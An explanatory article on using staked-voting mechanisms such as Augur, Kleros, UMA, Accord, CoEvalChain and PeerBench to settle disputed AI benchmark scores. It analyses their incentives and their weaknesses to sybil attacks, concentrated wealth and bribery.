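# Voting with stakes to settle disputed AI evaluation results: how it works, and how fake identities and wealth distort it

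## Disputed AI evaluations and the idea of paying voters to agree

Staked voting settles a disputed fact without a judge. Each voter puts up money and answers a question in secret, then gains money if the answer matches the majority's and loses money if it does not. Several blockchain systems, including Augur, Kleros and UMA, decide disputes with some version of it. The procedure never checks answers against the truth, so it relies on voters expecting each other to answer truthfully and doing the same in order to match. Staked voting might be useful for disputes over AI test results, because money and policy now depend on those results and the people who report them often have an interest in the outcome.

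### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of test items and turns the outputs into a score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework for writing such tests, splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each input with a target answer. In one sample, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, the question is where she will look for it, and the target is "pantry". The solver gives the model each input and collects the output, sometimes with extra prompting or tools. The scorer compares the output with the target, and is often a second model because models tend to answer in whole sentences. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), this kind of automatic grading is increasingly central to how organisations measure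 and compare AI capabilities.

*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the executed score, s, which the scoring rule produces from the model's actual outputs, and the reported score, s + ε, which the public sees. An honest and careful report has ε = 0. The executed score depends on a configuration, which consists of the prompts, the settings that govern how the model picks its words, and the hardware and software. It also depends on luck, because most models give somewhat different outputs on each run. Two evaluators (people or organisations that run a test and report the result) can therefore disagree because their runs produced different scores, or because one of them made a mistake or lied. An outsider who sees only the two reported scores cannot tell which of these happened.

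Buyers rely on these scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency, mentions procurement among the decisions that evaluations inform. Developers and regulators also use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to release. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) says the agency's tasks include national-security evaluations and guidelines for federal agencies that want to run their own evaluations.

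Some people bet on evaluation scores. Kalshi, an online exchange for bets on future events, offers a contract on which company's model will lead the coding average of the LiveBench leaderboard on the morning of 31 December 2026. Corrections to the leaderboard after the deadline will not count. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led narrowly with 85.99 to 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

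In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model scores 78% on a test whose items are secret, but an outside evaluator runs the same test and gets 71%. The developer has a contract with a customer that pays only if the model reaches 75%, so the payment depends on which score is accepted. Even averaging the two scores would decide the case against the developer, because the average is 74.5%, half a point too low.

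Test items are kept secret because a model that was trained on them can score well from memory. For this reason, the testing programme that NIST (2026) launched in July runs volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. But secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the run. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) observes that when several organisations evaluate each other's models, an operator can claim to have run a test blind and nobody can verify it. The paper proposes a blockchain that enforces and records the sequence of steps in each evaluation. This record would help the customer in the 75% case, but someone would still have to decide which score counts.

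### Blockchains, oracles and stakes

A blockchain is a public log of transactions. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes Bitcoin's log and the protocol that maintains it, which many participants run together without a central operator. A token is a unit of value that people can hold, send or sell, and the blockchain records who owns it. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that moves tokens when certain conditions hold.

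The customer could lock the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that releases it if the score is at least 75%. As *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) explains, smart contracts can verify mathematical claims with certainty but cannot independently verify claims about the state of the world. The contract would therefore need an oracle, a system that reports outside facts to it, to supply the score. The customer and the developer could appoint one company as the oracle, but both would have to trust it. Staked voting instead gives the job to many people, each of whom locks up tokens, called a stake, that they can lose. Taking part of a stake as a penalty is called slashing.

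### Focal points

The idea behind the vote predates blockchains. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people to imagine that they had to meet somebody in New York City. They had not agreed on a place and could not communicate, and they knew the other person faced the same problem. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked to guess the hour as well. Schelling used the term focal point, and others often say Schelling point, for an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

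Grand Central is no more correct than any other meeting place. In *Thomas Schelling*, a 2005 interview with Aaron Steelman, Schelling attributed the answer to the background of the people who gave it, many of them students in the 1950s. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, couples often met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. Later students "almost never" gave that answer. A focal point depends on the background of a particular group, which could matter a good deal if the voters on an AI evaluation are part machine-learning engineers and part token traders.

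Another of Schelling's puzzles is closer to a staked vote. Five candidates received 29, 28, 19, 15 and 9 votes on a first ballot. The respondent does not care who wins the second ballot but gets a reward for voting with the majority, and all the voters know that the others are in the same position. Of 22 respondents, 20 voted for Robinson, who had led by one vote. Schelling then tried a version in which Robinson had tied with another candidate, Jones. He expected people to struggle, but 16 out of 18 picked Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

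People whose pay depends on agreement are evidently good at agreeing, and they will use any clue available. In the dispute over the 75% contract, that clue might be the evidence, or it might be the developer's 78% if that figure came out first and more people heard it. If the ballot asked for a score instead of a yes or no, voters might even choose the midpoint of 74.5%, much as 36 out of 40 people claimed exactly $50 when Schelling had them divide $100 without talking.

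### The SchellingCoin game

In *SchellingCoin*, Vitalik Buterin (2014), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to build an oracle that would give smart contracts the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Users first submit a hash of their answer, a string of characters that fixes the answer without revealing it. In the next round they publish their answers, and the program checks them against the hashes. This two-step ballot is usually called commit-reveal. The program then sorts the answers by size and rewards everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

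Buterin argued that truth is "arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there". He compared the scheme to detectives questioning suspects in separate rooms. The suspects can easily match each other's stories by telling the truth, but it is very hard for them to come up with the same lie. Buterin thought the scheme could also report the temperature in Berlin, or the result of a computation that takes a lot of work to verify. An AI evaluation is fairly close to that last case.

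A simpler version of the game exists for questions with a short list of answers, such as whether the model reached 75%. Schuh (2026) describes it in *Accord*, a design for an arbitration system on the Solana blockchain. A voter who holds h tokens gains δh for voting with the majority and loses δh for voting against it, where δ is a fixed fraction. With 100 tokens and δ = 0.1, the voter gains or loses 10 tokens.

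| | The others vote for the true answer | The others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter chooses the true answer** | +δh | −δh |
| **Voter chooses the false answer** | −δh | +δh |

If everyone votes for the true answer, a voter who switches alone loses δh instead of gaining it. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The right-hand column works the same way. If everyone votes for the false answer, a lone truth-teller loses δh, so "all vote false" is also an equilibrium, and it pays just as well. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) gives a table with the same two equilibria, using a reward of P for matching the others and nothing for voting differently.

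Voters' expectations decide between them. Let q be the probability a voter assigns to the majority choosing the true answer. If that voter is too small to swing the result, voting for the true answer pays δh(2q − 1) on average. In the example with 100 tokens, that is 6 tokens at q = 0.8 and nothing at q = 0.5. Below 0.5, the voter does better by voting for the false answer. Truth affects the payoff only through q, when voters have looked at good evidence and expect others who look at the same evidence to reach the same conclusion. Agreement alone is weak evidence, and Yang and colleagues make the same point about AI scores, where coordinated reports can agree with each other and still be biased.

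Focal points may also not apply here, because Schelling's puzzles forbid communication. Voters on an open blockchain can talk on public forums before they vote and make binding deals through smart contracts, so *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* concludes that the coordination game is unlikely to work in practice. Buterin had conceded in 2014 that large collusions might break the scheme. The reply was that moving everyone away from an established focal point is itself a massive coordination problem, and that anyone who benefits from the oracle has a reason to resist the change. This reply seems right for a small group of plotters with little money, but much less so for a developer with a large payment at risk.

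### The case for the method, in five premises

The argument for settling evaluation disputes by staked vote needs five things to be true:

1. Voters can find the true answer from the evidence they get.
2. Finding it pays better than copying or guessing.
3. Extra accounts give no extra weight.
4. No interested party holds, or can cheaply buy, a majority of the weight.
5. Bribing voters costs more than a false verdict is worth.

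If all five hold, the verdict is probably true and costly to falsify.

Premise 1 assumes that the dispute has an answer, which is sometimes doubtful in real disputes over evaluations. It also requires voters to be competent as well as honest. Schuh separates the two because an honest voter can still be wrong. If three voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 35% of the time, and adding more such voters makes it even less likely to be right. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* more strictly requires the answer to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Informally, anyone with a web browser could check it quickly. The winner of an election meets this requirement, but a score on a secret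 test does not, at least until somebody shows the voters the items or the logs.

The second premise depends on whether studying the evidence earns a voter more than it costs. Suppose studying costs c and raises the voter's chance of matching the majority from q₀ to q₁. Under the SchellingCoin payoff, this increases the voter's expected payoff by 2δh(q₁ − q₀), so a voter who cares only about money will study if that amount exceeds c. For the voter with 100 tokens, going from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth 6 tokens. If running the model again on the test costs more than that, the voter does better by guessing.

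Premise 3 is meant to rule out a sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by posing as many. Buterin's protocol had no defence of its own and relied on proof of work or proof of stake, which tie influence to computing power or to token holdings. Counting tokens instead of accounts prevents the attack in theory, because a voter who spreads 100 tokens over ten accounts still votes with 100 tokens and earns the same total.

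The drawback of that fix is plutocracy, or influence in proportion to wealth, which is why the argument needs premise 4. The developer can buy tokens like anyone else, and a party with more than half the votes can set the result alone. A smaller share might be enough. Buterin thought a coalition with 49% would probably break the scheme by announcing a false answer in advance, because other voters would follow for fear of ending up in the minority. He thought a coalition with 1% would probably fail, but did not know where the threshold lies between the two.

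Premise 5 compares the cost of a false verdict with everything anyone could gain from it, including outside the vote. The developer would gain the contract payment, plus whatever a certified 75% is worth with other customers or in a betting market. In the simplest mechanism of *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, where tokens lose all their value once their owners have voted falsely, the total gain must stay below half the market value of all the voting tokens. That bound does not carry over to SchellingCoin, which rewards the members of a lying majority instead of penalizing them. An attacker can either buy a majority or bribe one, so Schuh sets the safe limit at the cheaper of the two and advises that applications file only disputes worth less than that.

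## How Augur, Kleros and UMA decide a dispute

Suppose the developer and the customer agreed in advance to let one of these systems decide whether the model reached 75%. A smart contract holds the payment until it receives a yes or a no. On Augur, the two sides could spend weeks outbidding each other. On Kleros, the evidence would go to a few paid jurors. With UMA, the contract might release the payment within two hours if nobody objected in time.

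### Augur: growing bonds and a fork

Augur is a platform for betting on future events, and its oracle determines which bets pay. Its voting token is REP, short for Reputation. In the procedure described in the platform's white paper, *Augur* (2015), the creator of a market chooses a designated reporter, who has 24 hours after the event to report the outcome. The creator also names a source for the answer, such as a web page, and puts up a bond in REP that becomes stake on the reported outcome. If the developer created the market and named itself as reporter, it would report "yes", which would become the tentative outcome.

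Any REP holder can challenge this by staking on another outcome, which may be "no" or, if the question was badly worded, "invalid". The challenge succeeds once the stake on the new outcome is twice the total stake on all the others. If the developer's bond was 100 REP, its opponents need 200 to make "no" the tentative outcome. The developer's side then needs another 300 to bring "yes" up to 400, and the opponents need another 600 to bring "no" up to 800. Each later bond is twice the one before, and any number of people can contribute to it. If the developer's side gives up when "no" has reached 800, it loses its 400 REP. Augur burns 80 of them and divides the other 320 among the people who staked on "no", a 40% return.

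If neither side gives up, the token forks (splits into rival versions) when a single bond reaches 2.5% of all REP. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* lists that final bond as 275,000 REP, which implies a total supply of about 11 million. Starting from 100 REP, it would take twelve successful challenges to reach that size.

The fork creates a separate "universe" for each possible outcome. Holders have 60 days to move their REP into one of these universes and cannot move it back. Any REP they don't move in time stays locked in the old universe. Anyone who staked on "yes" during the dispute can move that stake only to the Yes universe. The outcome whose universe receives the most REP becomes final. Every other unresolved market on Augur has to wait until the fork ends.

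Holders are supposed to choose the true universe because they want their tokens to keep their value. REP earns its owners a share of Augur's trading fees. Traders presumably won't bet in a universe where reporters have lied, so REP there would earn nothing and should be worth nothing. *Augur* expects this to happen even if the false universe receives more REP than the true one. But if the true answer is "no" and the developer's allies move more REP than everybody else, the smart contract still pays the developer. The customer does not get the money back, even though the allies' tokens become worthless.

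This deterrent also depends on REP having a high total value. An attacker has to move about half of all REP into the false universe, where it loses its value. The attacker could gain at most all the money in Augur's unresolved markets, plus the money in outside bets that copy Augur's results. Assuming outside bets are half as large as Augur's own, *Augur* concludes that all REP together must be worth at least three times the money in Augur's markets. REP traded at around $0.78 in late January 2026, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. At that price the whole supply was worth less than $9 million, enough to protect less than $3 million in bets on Augur. A developer's contract that only reads Augur's verdict would count as an outside bet, and Augur has no way to measure how many of those exist.

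That January, the Lituus Foundation, which now oversees Augur's development, published a design for a successor. Augur Lituus would create new REP after a fork and auction it, so an attacker would have to buy a dominant share twice. According to The Defiant, the white paper puts the cost of an attack at about 134% of the value of all REP, up from 92% under the existing design. The older white paper's model gives only 50% for the existing design, so the two papers evidently calculate the cost differently.

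Augur has meanwhile tested its existing fork mechanism in public. Micah Zoltu, a community member, had raised REP to trigger a fork on purpose and warned contributors that they would lose their deposits, as The Defiant's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week* reported. In 2026 a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission led to a fork. Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week dispute with growing bonds, and the same blog later announced the fork. Coindar listed it for 4 June, so the 60-day migration period would have ended in early August. Lituus was still a proposal during this "Moon Fork", according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*. Eight weeks of bonds and 60 days of migration add up to almost four months, and the developer might well have released another model by then.

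### Buterin's argument for forking

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, explained why a system might need something as disruptive as a fork. If 80% of voters choose B and 20% choose A, B may be true and the 20% bribed, or A may be true and the 80% bribed. A program that has only the votes cannot tell which. Buterin calls such a mechanism objective, because anyone can run it knowing only its rules and the published data. A subjective mechanism also needs outside knowledge, so it can draw on people's ability to recognise a lie.

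In a purely subjective system, every disagreement would split the system in two and users would pick the copy they trusted. Buterin objected that people would have to make far too many choices, and that some users are machines, such as a fridge or another smart contract, and cannot choose at all.

To reduce the number of choices, Buterin proposed keeping the majority vote but letting anyone "raise the alarm" with a large deposit, which forces a split. Let P be the normal reward for voting with the majority, and let the deposit be 50P. If the majority told the truth, a voter who opposes it and raises the alarm loses the deposit and a further 10P. If the majority lied, that voter gains 55P, compared with P for going along with the lie. This leaves SchellingCoin with only the true one of its two equilibria, provided that users abandon the false copy after a split.

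Buterin suggested that the machines follow the copy whose token has the higher market price. Augur also splits, but its contracts instead follow the universe with the most REP.

The customer's smart contract is one of those machines, and I doubt the price would help it much.

Buterin's example of a lie is that the temperature in San Francisco is four billion degrees, which every trader would know is false. Traders who cannot see a secret test's items have no similar way to tell that a score of 75% is false, so the two tokens might sell for similar prices.

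### Kleros: a jury drawn by lot

Kleros gives each dispute to a small jury. It runs on Ethereum and has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to Schuh. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes how a case proceeds. When the parties set up their contract, they choose a court, the number of jurors and the possible rulings, which here might be "pay the developer" and "refund the customer". Kleros always adds "refuse to arbitrate". Once a dispute starts, both sides submit evidence.

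People who want to be jurors stake PNK, Kleros's token, in a court that suits their skills. Lesaege and colleagues give the example of Chief, a software developer in Nairobi who stakes 2,000 PNK in a court for disputes about website quality. Kleros draws Chief and two others from almost 3,000 candidates and gives them three days to decide. A candidate's chance of being drawn is proportional to their stake, and someone with a large stake can be drawn more than once for the same case, which gives them several votes. In a dispute over an AI evaluation, the developer and the customer would presumably want a court whose jurors have run such evaluations.

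Jurors whose votes match the final ruling, known as coherent votes, receive fees and part of the stakes of the jurors who voted differently. A losing party can appeal, and each appeal replaces a panel of N jurors with a new one of 2N + 1. Focal points depend on jurors not communicating, and Lesaege and colleagues argue that appeals also partly restore this condition, because jurors' pay depends on the decisions of appeal jurors who have not yet been drawn and so cannot be contacted.

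Kleros uses commit-reveal to keep votes sealed until all the jurors have had a chance to vote. If votes were visible at once, everyone would want to vote last. The Ethereum Foundation's *On Anti Pre Revelation Games* (2015) points out that this would give control to whoever assembles the final block of transactions. To seal a vote, each juror combines it with a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing. Without the salt, an observer could work out a yes-or-no vote by hashing both answers and seeing which one matches.

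Jurors can still collude when votes are sealed. A juror who wants to sell a vote can prove how they voted by sharing the vote and the salt, since anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Schuh suggests paying a bounty to anyone who reports a leaked vote and slashing the juror who leaked it, but leaves this for a later version of Accord.

### A case with numbers: Accord

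Accord, the Solana system that Schuh described in October 2026, keeps most of Kleros's incentives. Its worked example is about a freelance job, but the same numbers fit the 75% dispute. The customer files the case and pays 20 USDC, a token worth about $1. Three jurors share 15 USDC, and the other 5 go into a fund that rewards successful appeals. Each juror has staked at least 1,000 units of some token and could lose 200 of them.

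Suppose two jurors vote that the model reached 75% and one votes that it did not. If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the two in the majority each get 7 USDC, after rounding down, and 100 units from the third juror's stake. The whole process takes about four days.

Now suppose the customer appeals, a panel of seven rules that the model fell short, and the case ends there. Accord pays every round according to the final ruling. The lone dissenter on the first panel now collects all 15 USDC and 400 units, and the other two jurors lose 200 units each. A juror who cares about money should therefore vote for the answer that the last panel is likely to give. Appeals get more expensive as the panels grow:

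| Jurors on the panel | Fees for the jurors | Total paid up front |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 USDC | 20 USDC |
| 7 | 35 USDC | 75 USDC |
| 15 | 75 USDC | 155 USDC |
| 31 | 155 USDC | 315 USDC |

The up-front payment for an appeal includes a bond as large as the jurors' fees, and the appellant normally gets the bond back. Anyone can appeal, so a rival developer or a safety organisation could pay for an appeal even if the customer had settled. But nobody has to appeal, and an attacker could pay the loser to let the deadline pass.

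How much the larger panels help depends on how accurate each juror is. Schuh calculates that if jurors are independent and each is right 55% of the time, a panel of three reaches the right answer 57% of the time and a panel of 31 reaches it 71% of the time. If each juror is right 90% of the time, the first panel of three is already right 97% of the time, so appeals add little.

The example's 200-unit penalty may be too harsh for a fee of 5 USDC per case. Schuh gives two to ten times the fee as a common range, and the penalty falls within it only if each unit is worth between 5 and 25 cents. If each unit were worth a dollar, the penalty would be forty times the fee, and a juror who earned only the fee would have to match the final ruling about 98% of the time to break even.

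Accord can also ask jurors for a number instead of a choice. It takes the median of their answers and by default treats any vote within 1% of the result as coherent. That is a poor fit for this dispute. If the ruling were 75%, the tolerance would be 0.75 percentage points, so a juror who answered 74.5% would still be paid, even though the customer owes nothing at 74.5%.

The handling of evidence is more useful here because the test items are secret. The customer can encrypt the evidence and send it to an operator, who decrypts it and re-encrypts it for each juror. The blockchain stores only a hash, which jurors use to check that nobody has altered the files. The operator and every juror still see all the evidence, and there can be up to 56 jurors if the case goes through all four panels.

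Kleros draws tokens, so a juror who holds many can get several votes on a panel, whereas Accord draws jurors and gives each one seat per round, with an equal vote. Each juror in Accord is a cryptographic key, and a rich person can own many keys, although a pool may also require credentials.

The other major difference is that Accord has no fork, whereas Kleros can split PNK into rival versions if an attacker gains a majority of it. In Accord, each pool of jurors has its own staking token, so an attacker who captures one pool does not capture the rest, but there is no way to restore the captured pool.

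A fork is also harder to use for a court than for a betting market. *Cryptoeconomic oracles*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, observes that Augur disputes are usually about whether an event has happened, whereas reasonable Kleros jurors often disagree. Unsure token holders may refuse to commit to either side of a fork, and an attacker could then win with less than 51% of the tokens. Another post on the forum, *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, argues that a fork should let an honest minority escape an attacker but not split the community whenever honest people disagree. The two evaluators in the 75% case might both be honest and have used different settings, so this problem would probably come up often.

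### UMA: an answer stands unless someone objects

UMA holds a vote only if somebody disputes an answer. According to UMA's *FAQs*, a person proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. The challenge period usually lasts between two hours and two days. Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA, says its challenge period is two hours and the bond is typically $750.

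With those settings, someone could propose that the model reached 75%, and the customer would have two hours to notice and put up $750 to dispute it. If the dispute succeeded, the customer would earn half the proposer's bond, or $375. A customer who missed the window would owe the full contract payment, so such a contract should allow much more time.

On Polymarket, the first dispute only leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to UMA's token holders. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a current case, a bet on whether bitcoin would move from wallets linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator. Two people proposed "yes", and both proposals were challenged.

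Everyone who has staked UMA can vote, with one vote per token. Voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 to reveal them. They can discuss the evidence in a public channel during this time, so they can learn each other's opinions even while the votes are sealed. For a result to count, at least 5 million UMA must take part and at least 65% of all staked UMA must back the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to another round. UMA's *DVM 2.0* allows a question to be deleted after four failed rounds, while a later proposal gives the number as five. A deleted question has no answer, so the money in the developer's contract would be stuck unless the contract provided for that case.

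A UMA voter who is wrong or absent loses only 0.1% of their stake, or 1 UMA out of 1,000, compared with 200 units out of 1,000 in the Accord example. Correct voters share the penalties in proportion to their stake. If exactly 65% of the stake voted for the winning answer, a correct voter with 1,000 UMA would gain about 0.54 UMA. Stakers also earn roughly 16% to 21% a year, however they vote. UMA says the real protection is that unstaking takes a week, so a false result would destroy much of the token's value before voters could sell.

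UMA recently raised its threshold from 50% to 65%. Its proposal, *Increase SPAT to 65%*, argued that the old rule let a result stand when nearly half the voters disagreed. In 2025 an average of 92% of staked tokens took part in each vote. Fourteen votes failed to reach the threshold in the year before the proposal, and the leading answer in those votes averaged 45% of the stake. Thirteen of them passed in the second round, where the average rose to 77%.

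UMA takes this as evidence that voters reach a stronger consensus with more time. The voters may have found better evidence or clearer rules, but they had also seen the first result and would be paid for agreeing with the majority. Their situation was very close to Schelling's second ballot, where nearly everyone backed the narrow leader. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

Polymarket's version also relies on people whom users have to trust. In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin audited code connecting Polymarket's new contracts to UMA's "managed" oracle. This oracle lets administrators restrict proposals to approved addresses, although according to Polymarket's guide anyone can propose an answer. Administrators can also change the bond and the challenge period for a particular question, and only an approved resolver can settle it.

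After a first dispute, the audited system opens a replacement question and uses the answer to that one. UMA's voters still decide the original question, but their verdict does not affect the market. The code does not limit how long a market can stay unresolved, and Polymarket's administrator can settle it. Using this system for an AI evaluation would bring back some of the trusted intermediaries that staked voting was supposed to replace.

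### What a stake buys

| System | Who votes | What stake buys | What a losing voter forfeits | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Augur** | Any REP holder who stakes on an outcome or moves tokens in a fork | Weight in a bond, and one vote per token in a fork | The whole stake on that outcome | A fork |
| **Kleros** | Jurors drawn from the stakers in a court | A chance of being drawn, possibly for several votes | Part of the stake | Larger panels, then a fork |
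| **Accord** | Jurors drawn from a pool | A chance of being drawn, for one vote per round | A fixed amount, 200 units in the example | A panel of 31, with no fork |
| **UMA** | Everyone who has staked UMA | One vote per token | 0.1% of the stake | Repeated votes, then deletion |

The column on what stake buys matters most for plutocracy. Voters forfeit stake only when they lose, so even a large penalty does not deter somebody who owns enough tokens to decide the vote. Augur's fork is meant to be an exception, because a false universe should be worthless even if it wins.

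How a system turns stake into votes determines how many tokens a person needs to win a dispute and how reliably those tokens secure the win. Someone with 30% of the staked UMA has 30% of the vote in every dispute. With 30% of the stake in a Kleros court, where jurors are drawn at random, the same person would hold no seats on some panels and a majority on others, and an appeal would mean a new draw. The random draw and appeals no longer protect against a party that holds more than half the stake, because larger panels make that party more likely to win.

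## Systems that already pay AI evaluators for agreement

Augur, Kleros and UMA take disputes of any kind. A few projects have applied the same payment rule to AI evaluation. Yang and colleagues designed CoEvalChain, which pays evaluators to report a score close to everyone else's, but they have only simulated the payments. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues proposed PeerBench, which ranks the reviewers of AI tests by how well they agree, and put a prototype online. Bittensor, a running blockchain network, pays people to grade AI work under rules set out in its *Yuma Consensus*. Polymarket takes bets on AI leaderboards and sends disputes about them to UMA.

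| System | Status | What people judge | What earns money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoEvalChain** | Prototype with simulated payments | A model's score on a benchmark | A report close to the median |
| **PeerBench** | Online prototype, with collateral as part of an "ideal workflow" | The quality of a test | Ratings that rise and fall with the consensus |
| **Bittensor** | Running | The quality of AI work | Grades no higher than half the stake supports |
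| **Polymarket with UMA** | Running | What a leaderboard showed at a set time | A vote that matches the majority, if there is a dispute |

### CoEvalChain: a bell curve around the median

CoEvalChain chooses evaluators for each task by reputation, which it weights less for people who have already done many tasks. It also prefers evaluators whose employer, job and education differ from those of the evaluators it has already picked. It then splits the benchmark into parts with the same mix of easy and hard questions, and gives each question to a fixed number of evaluators. They stake tokens, run their questions and submit their scores by commit-reveal. A filter drops scores far from the median and combines the rest into one score for that round.

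Each task pays out 100 tokens. An evaluator who reports a score s gets a weight of

w = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²),

where M is the median report. This is a bell curve, and σ sets its width. To find σ, the system takes every report's distance from M, finds the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD) and multiplies it by a constant k between 1 and 1.5. Evaluators then share the 100 tokens in proportion to their weights.

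Suppose five evaluators report 70, 71, 71, 72 and 80, and k = 1. The median is 71. The distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 9, so the MAD is 1 and σ is also 1.

| Report | Distance from the median | Weight | Reward in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0.61 | 19 |
| 71 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| 71 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.61 | 19 |
| 80 | 9 | Almost 0 | 0 |

With k = 1.5 the curve is wider, and the first four rewards become 22, 28, 28 and 22. The evaluator who reported 80 still gets nothing, whether they made the number up or were the only one to use the right settings. The formula doesn't reduce the stake, so they lose only the missed reward and the cost of running the test.

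Because σ depends on the reports, the tolerance grows when evaluators disagree. If they had reported 61, 66, 71, 76 and 81, the MAD would be 5, and an evaluator five points from the median would get a weight of 0.61, the same as one who was a point away in the earlier example. If three of the five evaluators report 71, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so a working system would need a special rule. This might happen often on a short test, where only a few scores are possible.

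Splitting the benchmark could also cost an honest evaluator money. Yang and colleagues compared scores on two parts of the same benchmark after balancing them for difficulty. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the scores differed by at most 0.17 points for both models they tried. But on HumanEval, a coding test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.95 on one part and 90.44 on the other. If the reward formula compares evaluators who received different parts, whoever gets the harder one could look like an outlier despite working correctly.

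Yang and colleagues define the Schelling point as the score that participants are most likely to see as salient, which need not be the true score. They assume that an honestly obtained score will be the salient one, but acknowledge that focal-point reasoning alone "does not establish a truthful equilibrium". The same limitation applies to SchellingCoin.

### Less spread in the scores

CoEvalChain's main experimental result is that its scores vary less than those of a central evaluator using a single configuration. Yang and colleagues tested five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on five benchmarks. For each of the 25 combinations, they collected ten scores from each method, running every question ten times per score. The standard deviation of CoEvalChain's scores was smaller in 22 combinations, equal in one and larger in two. For Qwen3-14B on GPQA-Diamond, a set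 of hard science questions, it was 0.92 points, compared with 4.25 for the central evaluator.

A smaller spread may not mean a more accurate score, which is what the customer in the 75% dispute needs. On LiveCodeBench, another coding test, the central evaluator gave Qwen3-14B an average score of 54.71, with a standard deviation of 3.29. CoEvalChain gave it 43.45, with a standard deviation of only 0.48, and the 95% confidence intervals are far from overlapping. Both averages may be correct for the settings that produced them, since CoEvalChain used several configurations and three types of Nvidia chip. But a contract that pays for scores above 50% would pay under the central evaluator and not under CoEvalChain, and the size of the spread doesn't show which method the contract refers to.

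The filter probably accounts for part of the reduction, because dropping reports far from the median makes the average steadier whether or not those reports were right. The mix of hardware is unlikely to be the cause. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-14B's scores varied more on mixed chips than on a single type, on all three benchmarks tested. When Yang and colleagues fed coordinated false reports into the system, the confidence interval narrowed while the score moved away from the honest value.

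The evidence on payments is weaker. In the simulation, most rewards fell between 7.5 and 14 tokens, and about 3% were close to zero. These figures describe how the formula would divide money among a set of reports. They can't show how evaluators would behave if the money were real, which is the main question for a system that relies on incentives.

### PeerBench: reviewers who rate the tests

PeerBench instead has reviewers vote on the tests. Wohnig and colleagues want AI evaluation to work more like a supervised exam, with secret questions that nobody uses again after publication. Contributors write the tests and a program that scores the answers, and commit to both with a hash before any model takes the test. A central server then runs the registered models on the test and assigns the test to reviewers at random. At least three reviewers must rate it as −1, 0, 1 or 2.

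The scoring program produces the models' scores, and the reviewers only rate the test. Their ratings still affect the leaderboard, because a model's overall score is an average in which better tests count for more. A test's quality is the average of its ratings, weighted by each reviewer's reputation. Its weight in the leaderboard is

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (contributor's reputation / 100),

with the reputation term capped at 2 and the total never below zero.

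Suppose the developer's model gets 80% on one test and 65% on another, and both contributors have a reputation of 100. If every reviewer rates both tests 0, each test has a weight of 0.3 and the model's average is 72.5%. Then one reviewer of the first test changes their rating from 0 to 2. This reviewer has a reputation of 0.9 and the other two have 0.3 each, so the test's quality rises to 1.2 and its weight to 1.14. This one change raises the model's average past 75%, to 76.9%, even though the model's answers and its score on each test stay the same.

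A reviewer's reputation is the Pearson correlation between their ratings and the final quality of the same tests. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a reviewer who rates every test exactly one point too high still has a reputation of 1. The final quality also includes the reviewer's own rating. In the example above, the reviewer with a reputation of 0.9 supplies 60% of the consensus and will later earn reputation for agreeing with it.

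PeerBench also lets reviewers see a test's existing reviews. Unlike Kleros and UMA, it has no sealed ballot, so a late reviewer can match the earlier ones.

Money has a smaller role than reputation so far. Wohnig and colleagues describe what they call an ideal workflow, in which participants put up collateral and lose some of it for malicious tests or for "systematic deviation from consensus". The live prototype may well run without collateral. Its central server authenticates uploads, schedules reviews, updates reputations and can punish misconduct that the reviewers missed. Whoever runs the server therefore has final authority, much like a single company acting as the oracle.

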